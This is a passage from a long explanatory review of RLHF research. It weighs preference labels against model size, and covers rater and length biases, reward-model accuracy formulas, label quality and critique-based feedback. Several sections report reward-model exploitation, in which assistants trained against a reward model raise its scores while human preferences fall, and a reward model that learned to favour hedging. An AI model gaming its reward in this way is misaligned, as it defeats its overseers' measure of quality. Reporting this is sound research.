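Wang and colleagues found an exchange rate, whereas the InstructGPT experiment gave only lower bounds. A T5 model of about 770 million parameters, trained on 757 tasks, scored 48.0. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4. About six times as many tasks made up for having about a quarter of the parameters, which corresponds to an r of a little under 0.8 in the exchange-rate formula. Scores rose steadily as the number of tasks multiplied, but examples beyond the first 64 per task added nothing. The estimate rests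 on a single pair of models, and it concerns a variety of tasks with known answers, not human preferences. Still, testing the claim about feedback requires this kind of measurement.

### The prompts and the raters

InstructGPT's test prompts came mainly from people using an earlier InstructGPT model. These users probably asked for things that such a model did well, and some will have stopped using it when it did badly. The choice of raters could also favor InstructGPT, because the same 40 contractors supplied training labels and judged the results, so a model that had learned their tastes would score well.

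Ouyang and colleagues anticipated both objections. InstructGPT kept its lead with new customers, with new raters and on prompts written for GPT-3, so it is unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of particular contractors.

The tests with new customers and new raters do not show that the preference extends far beyond OpenAI's own setting. The new customers used the same product, and OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. The new raters came from the same two vendors, though they had not taken the screening test. Raters also had to guess what a customer wanted, because they had not written the prompts and could not see how the customer would use the answer. The researchers acknowledged that their models follow the preferences of a specific group, shaped by the researchers' own instructions, rather than human preferences in general.

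Other studies have the same weakness. LIMA may have had the same advantage on its own test that InstructGPT had on OpenAI's, because Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They tried to keep the people writing training prompts apart from those writing test prompts, but admit that the two groups had significant contact.

Raters can also inflate the exchange rate by failing to notice what extra parameters contribute. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models of different sizes and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable,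 and attributed the plateau to the raters, who were crowd workers with brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

If raters can't tell a 13-billion-parameter model from a 52-billion-parameter one, no further increase in size will match an improvement they can see, such as a clearer layout. Measured in parameters, feedback will then seem enormously valuable, regardless of what it actually did. OpenAI screened its contractors and worked closely with them, so the problem was probably smaller in its comparisons.

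### Length and style

RLHF tends to make answers longer, and raters may simply like long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF could be explained by length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and machine-generated preferences between replies in a dialogue (RLCD). In each case they started from an SFT model and applied PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI had used.

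They then sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. If PPO had improved the answers themselves, the reward should have risen among answers of equal length. They also ran PPO with the reward model removed. In its place they put a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target number of tokens. An answer earns the full reward of 1 when it is exactly L tokens long, whatever it contains.

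| Preference data | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain within length bands | Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | Win rate over SFT, length-only PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% of total | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% of total | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% of total | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets for which people were asked to label their preferences, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. On all three, a reward that ignored content won about as often as one learned from preferences. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may also favour longer answers.

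Length alone does not explain the judges' choices. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, it won 48% of the time, at an average of 141 tokens. Length-only PPO won 56% of the time with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model prevents padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding content. In another run, they rescaled the learned reward during training, which cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128. Judges preferred these to the answers from ordinary PPO 49% of the time. For WebGPT, length seems to explain the reward model's scores better than the judges' choices.

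The results may not fully carry over to InstructGPT. The WebGPT reward model predicted held-out preferences with only 61.5% accuracy, which fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, after the researchers balanced the data by length. OpenAI's reward model reached 72.4%, and its policy won by a wider margin. But a reward model can't distinguish what raters value from whatever correlates with it in the labels, and longer answers were slightly more likely to win in all three datasets.

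Other features of style affect ratings too. Lin and colleagues prompted Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters with a few plain, correct example answers, then with URIAL's restyled examples and general instruction. The average score rose from 3.18 to 4.33, and the answers grew from 87 words to 200. Even the factuality score rose, from 3.56 to 4.16, although the prompt supplied no facts about most of the questions. Either a fuller style draws out more of the base model's knowledge, or it leads GPT-4 to rate accuracy more generously.

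Raters' preferences about tone can even make answers worse. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. They suspected that their instructions were partly responsible, because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had apparently learned to reward hedging.

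### Preferred and more capable

A model is preferred if raters choose its usual answers over another model's. It is more capable if it can solve problems that the other can't, even when both get the best available prompt. Adding parameters and training text tends to make a model both more preferred and more capable, so a claim such as "feedback is worth a hundredfold increase in size" sounds like it is about capability.

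In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The copy trained on mathematics was far more accurate on new GSM8K problems. However, GPT-4o, judging with the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had written for LIMA, preferred the answers of the copy trained on general examples, even though many of those answers were wrong. A human judge who did not check the arithmetic could easily make the same choice.

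Imitation models, which are open models fine-tuned on the answers of a stronger system such as ChatGPT, raise a similar concern, because copying that system's style does not give them its knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation does not always work as hoped and that accurate answers depend on a strong base model.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 1,000 answers, always choosing the most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answers went on. The researchers took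 this as direct evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The base model always saw the chat model's text up to that point, so it never had to begin an answer or recover from its own mistakes. The share of tokens that differ is also a poor measure of how much the differences matter. A single different digit can decide whether a calculation is right, and "sorry" at the start of an answer can turn help into a refusal. Lin and colleagues expected that programming, mathematics and acting as an agent might still require fine-tuning.

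Fine-tuning can also lower scores on tests of ability, as InstructGPT's alignment tax showed. Lin and colleagues cite results for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 42.5 to 30.3 after fine-tuning on *Self-Instruct* data. After fine-tuning on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 36.9 to 2.8. Such a steep drop may be partly due to the model learning to answer briefly without showing its working, in which case the ability survives and a different prompt might recover it.

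Users' preference for aligned models still matters. A base model may be able to write a story about a frog but respond to the request with three more writing assignments, which doesn't help a user who wants the story. For such users, human feedback can help more than any realistic increase in model size, but it does so largely by making existing ability available rather than adding to it.

The table sets out what remains of the gap once researchers control for each confound.

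| Confound | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The base model does not treat the request as a task | Few-shot prefix (Ouyang and colleagues); worked examples (Wang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues) | About half of InstructGPT's lead in log-odds; 7 of some 33 points on short-answer tasks; almost nothing for Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters |
| The prompt suits only single questions, or sampling is too random | Two-turn examples and low temperature (Zhao and colleagues) | A clear advantage for fine-tuned versions of most models from 2023 and 2024 |
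| Demonstrations account for the gain, not preferences | SFT model of the same size (Ouyang and colleagues) | A 73% win rate for the model with preference training |
| The test resembles one model's training tasks | Testing on both customer prompts and public tasks | InstructGPT wins on the first and Tk-Instruct on the second |
| Raters judge a model trained on their own labels | New raters and new customers (Ouyang and colleagues) | Nearly all of the lead, within one company's product |
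| Raters miss the benefits of larger models | No direct control; ratings by model size show the problem (Askell and colleagues) | Unknown |
| Judges or reward models favour long answers | Comparison at equal length; length-only reward (Singhal and colleagues) | 2% to 53% of the gain in reward; no clear advantage in win rate over a length-only reward |
| Judges prefer answers that are no more accurate | Scoring correctness separately (*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*) | On mathematics problems, the preferred model was the less accurate one |

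## How many preference labels are worth a larger reward model

Three early studies varied the number of labels and the size of the reward model separately, but did not do the same for the assistant trained against it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained a general conversational assistant at Anthropic.

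### What a doubling adds

All three teams measured a reward model's accuracy on comparisons it had not trained on. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that a person chose. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of labels added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the number of parameters added about 1.8.

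Nakano and colleagues, by contrast, gained more from adding labels than from enlarging the reward model. They trained reward models at three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters) on up to about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the labels added about 1.8 points, while doubling the parameters added only about 0.4. They described the trends with size as noisier. They also spent less effort tuning the two smaller sizes, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit of a larger model.

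Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models, mostly at 52 billion parameters, and choose the better of two replies at every turn. They trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted the results with a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/(8×10^4))

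P is the number of parameters in the reward model, and D is the number of comparisons it was trained on. The divisors only set a reference point. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 72%. The largest model the researchers trained was about half that size.

The researchers trained each model on a single pass through the data and tracked its accuracy along the way, rather than training a separate model for each value of D. The models had already trained on comparisons assembled from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which D does not count. The formula therefore describes what Anthropic's own labels added to a model that had already learned something about which answers people prefer.

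### The exchange rate

Under the formula, doubling the labels adds 0.015·log 2 to accuracy, and multiplying the parameters by m adds 0.007·log m. The two gains are equal when m = 2^(15/7), or about 4.4, so doubling the labels improves accuracy as much as making the reward model 4.4 times as large.

Making a reward model 100 times larger raises its accuracy by 0.007·log 100. The smaller model would need 100^(7/15), or about 8.6, times as many labels to match it. For example, a 52-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 comparisons and a 520-million-parameter model trained on 86,000 should be equally accurate. Both fall within the range that Bai and colleagues tested.

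The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. Changing the base multiplies both gains by the same number, so it affects their size but not the exchange rate. With natural logarithms, doubling the labels adds 1.0 point and doubling the parameters adds 0.5; with base 10, the gains are less than half as large. The coefficients are also rounded. One printed as 0.007 could be anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075, and with rounding in both coefficients, the 8.6 could be anything from about 7 to 11.

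The table applies the same calculation to all three studies, using natural logarithms for the last row.

| Study | Points from doubling labels | Points from doubling parameters | Increase in parameters worth twice the labels | Increase in labels worth 100 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (summaries) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5-fold | about 1,900-fold |
| Nakano and colleagues (answers from the web) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 23-fold | 2.8-fold |
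| Bai and colleagues (helpful dialogue) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4-fold | 8.6-fold |

The rates differ greatly. The 1,900-fold increase in labels is not a realistic forecast, since even a developer starting with 8,000 labels would need about 15 million, and Stiennon and colleagues tested only an eightfold range. Even within that range, going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 helped only as much as making the reward model about 3.6 times as large.

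The studies disagree mostly about the effect of model size. Doubling the labels added between 1 and 2 points of accuracy in every study, while the gain from doubling the parameters varied by a factor of more than four. The studies used different tasks, and preference datasets also differ in how much a model can learn from each label. A developer could reasonably expect another doubling of labels to add about a point of accuracy, but on a new task, 8.6 times the labels may not replace a hundredfold increase in parameters.

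Anthropic's formula also leaves open which of the earlier readings of feedback is right, even for reward models. It can be rewritten as

accuracy ≈ constant + 0.007·log(P·D^(15/7))

This has the form of the exchange-rate reading, in which labels multiply parameters, with r equal to 15/7, or about 2.1. But the original version adds one term for parameters to another for labels, as in the separate-term reading. Both readings fit straight lines on a logarithmic scale. They differ only when the returns to size or labels depart from those lines, so distinguishing them would take a wider range of sizes and labels or much more precise measurements.

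### Where the fit stops working

Bai and colleagues fitted the formula only to comparisons about helpfulness. They had also asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. When they trained reward models on both kinds of comparison together, the trends were less regular.

They found a bigger problem when they trained the same seven sizes of model on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Accuracy did not improve smoothly with size. The models' behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they could not find a simple formula to describe it. They suggested that this change might be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

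That break falls inside the range over which Stiennon and colleagues reported an average gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size. If their models behaved the same way, the average combines a jump with much smaller gains elsewhere, and the exchange rate for summaries depends on whether a developer starts below or above the jump. It is more certain that larger reward models are more accurate. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) repeated the summarisation work with four random seeds and found the same effect, though it did not test the number of labels.

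The formula also has no ceiling, although accuracy must have one because people disagree about which answer is better. Labellers agreed with one another 72–73% of the time in the summarisation study and 73% in *WebGPT*. As with InstructGPT, that puts the best possible accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%. If the same range held for Anthropic's crowdworkers, the formula with natural logarithms implies that a developer starting from 72% would reach a ceiling of 73% by doubling the labels, but would need about 3,000 times as many to reach 84%. The formula fits the observed range equally well with either ceiling.

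Bai and colleagues did not report how often their crowdworkers agreed with one another. On about 320 comparisons, their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than the researchers did, so 63% is not an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. A reward model can therefore learn to predict one group's preferences very well even when another group would often choose differently.

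A reward model's accuracy also depends on which replies people are comparing. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three stages. In the first, the replies came from a model prepared by context distillation. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 replies and a reward model picked the best. In the third, the replies came from assistants already trained with RLHF, which the researchers replaced about once a week. Their final reward model scored 74% on comparisons from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. As assistants improve, it becomes harder to tell which of two good replies is better.

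These harder comparisons were still more useful for training. In a controlled test, the researchers trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The formula can't represent this difference because it treats all labels as equal. The result also supports the earlier argument that preference labels aren't just more training text.

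### From the judge to the assistant

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it produces a better assistant. Stiennon and colleagues tested the assistants directly by asking people to compare each model's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

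This is a fairer comparison than the one between InstructGPT and base GPT-3, because the larger model had also been trained to write summaries. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which may have raised their win rates. Correcting for length lowered those rates by about 5 points, which would still leave the small model well ahead.

But the supervised model had learned from summaries written by ordinary Reddit users, while the feedback took thousands of hours of paid work. The researchers could not afford to have labellers write a comparable number of good summaries. Some of the gap may therefore come from the care that went into the feedback, and a supervised model trained on equally careful summaries might have closed it. Like the InstructGPT experiment, the study did not compare assistants trained on different amounts of feedback.

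Nakano and colleagues varied the amount of human data used to train an assistant, but they used demonstrations instead of preference labels. Contractors answered questions using a simplified web browser, and GPT-3 learned to imitate their actions. A separate reward model scored the answers on the same log-odds scale as InstructGPT's reward model. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, and doubling the model's parameters raised it by about 0.09. By those figures, doubling the demonstrations raised the score as much as making the model about 2.7 times as large. The gain was small, since an answer that scores 0.13 higher would be preferred only about 53% of the time.

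Preference labels improved answers much more in the same project. The researchers had the 175-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one. People preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75. At 0.13 per doubling of demonstrations, gaining as much would take about 56 times as many. The extra demonstrations would take contractors more than 80,000 hours, at around 15 minutes each. The 16,000 comparisons took roughly 2,700 hours, at about 10 minutes each.

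That estimate goes far beyond the tested range, and the gain came from making 64 attempts at every question as well as from the labels. When the researchers instead trained the model against the reward model with reinforcement learning and had it answer once, its win rate was only 58%. The benefit of the same labels therefore depended heavily on how the developer used them.

A reward model also has to remain accurate as the assistant is trained to score higher on it. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and compared its scores with the other's. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the reward model used in training rose increasingly above those from the other.

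Larger reward models were harder to exploit in this way. When the researchers trained small assistants against equally small reward models, the assistants' outputs eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model. A small reward model trained on 8.6 times the labels may match the accuracy of one 100 times its size but still be easier to exploit. The researchers did not test whether additional labels provide the same protection as additional parameters. If they do not, the exchange rate calculated from accuracy overstates how well labels substitute for size.

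Human judgements confirmed the problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against the reward model improved their summaries, but that with enough training, people's preferences moved in the opposite direction to its scores. Anthropic's reward model also overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later versions of the assistant. Much of that error, however, arose because the assistant was trained to add one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers judged it over whole conversations.

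### Feedback in small and large assistants

The exchange rate treats labels and parameters as substitutes, so more of one reduces the need for the other. They can also be complements, where increasing one makes the other more valuable. Bai and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how feedback changed the assistants' abilities.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compares models before and after RLHF on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average scores of the smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the prompt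 included worked examples, the larger models' average scores stayed about the same.

Programming showed the same pattern, even though the feedback included hardly any code. The researchers applied RLHF, using ordinary conversations, to models they had already trained on Python. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs short functions written by the model, small models generally got worse and large ones improved. The largest model still did better with RLHF than without it when each version had up to 100 attempts at a problem. But a good prompt for the original code model worked slightly better than RLHF, so the feedback had probably made existing ability easier to use.

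Training on human feedback improved a small model's behavior but made it less capable, while a large model kept its ability or became better at showing it. No positive exchange rate between labels and parameters can describe these results, because feedback would then have raised the small model's scores too. On these tests, a developer can't replace a large model with a small one and more labels, because the small model benefits less from the labels.

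The results may overstate the advantage of larger models. Nearly all the comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so small models may have learned less from them about their own mistakes. The researchers also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, a format that helps large models and hurts small ones, which can make improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

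Size alone does not prevent an alignment tax either. InstructGPT's largest model scored lower on HellaSwag after reinforcement learning unless the researchers mixed in pretraining text. Bai and colleagues mixed in none, and their large models did not show the same drop. The two teams used different base models, labels and training settings, and neither study shows which of these caused the different results.

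Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised crowdworkers' helpfulness ratings by about the same amount for small and large assistants, even though it lowered small models' scores on standard tests.

The researchers linked this to how reward grew during training. For much of each run, the gain in reward was proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the initial one. They reasoned that if a policy changes by a small amount δ, its reward changes in proportion to δ, but the divergence grows in proportion to δ². The reward should therefore rise with the square root of the divergence as long as the changes remain small.

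When Bai and colleagues used the same reward model for policies of different sizes, larger policies started with a higher reward and gained about as much as smaller ones for a given amount of change, although small models were less stable. They conjectured that a developer could forecast a large assistant's reward by adding the gain seen in a small one to the large model's starting score. This would predict the reward model's score, not human preference.

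If performance improves only slowly with model size, even a moderate gain from feedback matches the effect of using many times as many parameters. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness and harmlessness "by a huge margin when compared to simply scaling models up". That is a fair description of crowdworkers' ratings, but the same feedback could make a small model perform worse on benchmarks.

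## Label quality against label quantity

Anthropic's formula counts every comparison equally, although some batches proved more useful for training than others. Counting works tolerably well for tokens because researchers can keep drawing text from the same mixture. The text varies in quality, but the second trillion tokens resemble the first. Whether labels can have a common unit depends on how much their quality varies and whether a single number can describe that quality.

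### What makes one label worth more than another

The quality of a label is how much it improves a model for a given purpose. It depends on how much the raters agree, how expert they are, how diverse the prompts are, how close the judged outputs are to the current model's own, and how much information each judgement contains.

Agreement is the easiest of these to convert into quantity. Suppose each rater departs from the majority view at random with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability A = (1 − p)² + p². Random errors shrink the margin by which right labels outnumber wrong ones to 1 − 2p, and detecting a margin takes a number of labels that grows as the inverse of its square. H labels are therefore worth about

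H·(1 − 2p)² = H·(2A − 1)

error-free ones. At the 73% agreement of OpenAI's contractors, a label is worth 0.46 of a perfect one, and raising agreement to 81% would be worth about a third more labels. This assumes that raters err independently and that all pairs are equally hard. It fails when raters share a bias, because people who all favour long answers agree more often without telling the model more about quality.

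Raters' expertise depends partly on what they can use to check answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised that average by 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 among the three sets themselves. When they also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. Under the full protocol, which also allowed search engines and AI assistants, it was 3.2 points.

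Zhou and colleagues got better results from demonstrations with diverse prompts, but it is less clear whether diversity also helps with preference labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Another model, trained only on votes from the mathematics forum, scored within three points of the first on all five benchmarks of general preferences.

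Labels on a model's own recent outputs are called on-policy. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes them as the best data for training but adds that the need for them is not well documented. He also says that a vendor might deliver purchased labels weekly over six weeks, and that labels often go stale if a team can't use them in training promptly.

The richness of a label is how much a rater can express with it. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. Developers also discard detail they have paid for. Anthropic's raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training used only which of the two answers they preferred. In a written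 critique, a rater can explain what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it, but this helps only if the model can use the explanation.

### When 10,000 labels beat 140,000

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. In UltraFeedback, language models wrote both the answers and the rankings. LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on samples of increasing size.

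More labels improved accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset. Doubling the number of SafeRLHF labels added 2.4 to 4.7 points, the largest gain among the four datasets and larger than in any of the early fits. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones did. That pattern fits the exchange-rate formula but not the separate-term formula. However, the models also came from different families, so parameter count may not be the cause.

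The benefit of more labels mostly disappeared on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets on most tasks, adding labels did not improve the score, and sometimes lowered it. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of sample size. In one comparison, which the surrounding results suggest was on safety, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

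HH-RLHF was the better dataset for reasoning, so the choice between it and SafeRLHF depends on what the developer wants to improve. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a SafeRLHF label is worth 14 HH-RLHF labels.

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training examples. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers called the datasets extremely tolerant of noise. Those percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave the model right only 55% of the time. Swapping labels also pushed the models' predicted preferences towards an even chance. Accuracy doesn't measure this shift, but it matters in reinforcement learning because the policy responds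 to the size of the reward.

The experiment roughly tests the agreement formula, which implies that randomly swapping 30% of the labels should do as much harm as discarding 84% of them. Models trained on datasets such as HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of the examples to reach 95% of their full accuracy, so they should have stayed near 95% after the swaps. The models trained on UltraFeedback and LMSYS came close, keeping 92% to 95%, but those trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79% to 93%. Even random errors, the simplest kind of poor quality, therefore have no consistent equivalent in lost labels.

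Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined set averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, half a point below the model trained on the best single dataset. Training on NVIDIA's human-annotated *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) alone gave 68.2, so adding the other datasets gained less than a point.

The choice of test can change which set of labels looks better. A reward model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted Chatbot Arena visitors' choices better than one trained on 55,000 votes (69.4% against 67.1%), but its average over all seven benchmarks was lower (61.7 against 62.5). Labels can even do harm, as when a reward model trained on comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness work predicted visitors' choices only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

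### Written feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested whether critiques could be more useful than comparisons. An OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary. The same model then wrote five revisions based on each critique and chose the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

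The experiment used 100, 1,000 and 5,000 critiques, and the summaries improved at each step. With 5,000, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same number of human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the model's unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. The margins of error are about 1.7 points, so the advantage over fine-tuning on human-written summaries is small. Three amounts of feedback are also too few to show much about how summary quality changes with the number of critiques.

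The critiques accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers asked the model to revise its summary without a critique, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. With a critique, the figure was 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%.

A comparison carries less information than a critique, but comparisons worked better in this study. Scheurer and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from a model that had not been trained on critiques. This method beat every version fine-tuned on critiques, but it required generating 64 summaries each time. Combining the two methods produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, so the models probably learned different things from critiques and comparisons.

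Only the largest models could follow written feedback accurately, but this was tested on a simpler task than summarization. The researchers told GPT-3 models of several sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and counted how often the result matched the correct sentence exactly. The 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7%. The researchers then used only the largest models for summaries, so they did not measure how well a small model learns from critiques of its summaries.

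If the result carries over, a developer can't make up for a small model by buying more written critiques, because the model can't act on them. But this limit applies to the model that writes the revisions, and in this study a different model learned from them. A large model could therefore turn critiques into good examples for a small one, which would learn from them by ordinary next-token prediction. The threshold is also specific to GPT-3, and a better-trained model might follow critiques at a much smaller size.

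### Preference sets in the millions

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, collected about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, and the answer with more net votes counts as preferred. All the labels therefore come from forum users rather than hired raters, and those users were judging forum posts, not outputs of the model in training.

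The choice of forum greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum, its accuracy on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness was 76.7% with Stack Exchange data, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit.

They then trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the Stack Exchange pairs and tracked their loss on 12 tests. A lower loss means a model better predicts which answer is preferred.

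| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant or incomplete answers (3 tests) | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Choosing correct answers in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following (6 tests) | No improvement on any test | Weak improvement on two tests; loss rises on some harder ones | Loss falls steadily on all tests |
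| Matching the preferences of website visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 (3 tests) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The power laws are the best evidence so far that preference data can behave like a pretraining input. But they appear on tests where one answer is demonstrably better, and not on the tests most similar to what InstructGPT's raters did. The middle row also doesn't fit a constant exchange rate, since the smallest model gained nothing from up to 15 million pairs.

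Wang and colleagues suspected that style hides some of the progress on preference tests. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed level, while accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model had first learned that longer answers usually win, and it learned the exceptions from later labels. A judge who simply likes long answers would see no benefit from those later labels. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests, but more training pairs still did not help.

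The point at which more labels stopped helping also depended on how the answers were judged. The researchers had the 72-billion-parameter reward model pick the best of 256 answers and scored its choices on two benchmarks that use AI judges. On Alpaca Eval, which tends to reward longer answers, the score peaked after 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, the score kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

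Forum votes can also replace some carefully collected labels. Wang and colleagues took the 72-billion-parameter model, already trained on forum votes, and trained it further on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. It scored 69.3% on a test of choosing correct code. Without the forum votes, the same base model scored 60.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 67.3% after training on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Training on 800,000 pairs gave 72.2% without the votes, and adding them raised the score by only 1.3 points.

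Liu and colleagues used a small amount of human checking to clean up 40 million existing pairs from public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. Annotators checked a small part, and language models labelled further pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Reward models trained on the results then sorted the rest, with language models resolving some of the disagreements. About 26 million pairs passed.

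The human share was tiny, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. It reports that annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or at most 1.9% of the 26 million. It also describes a team producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to about 100,000, or 0.4%.

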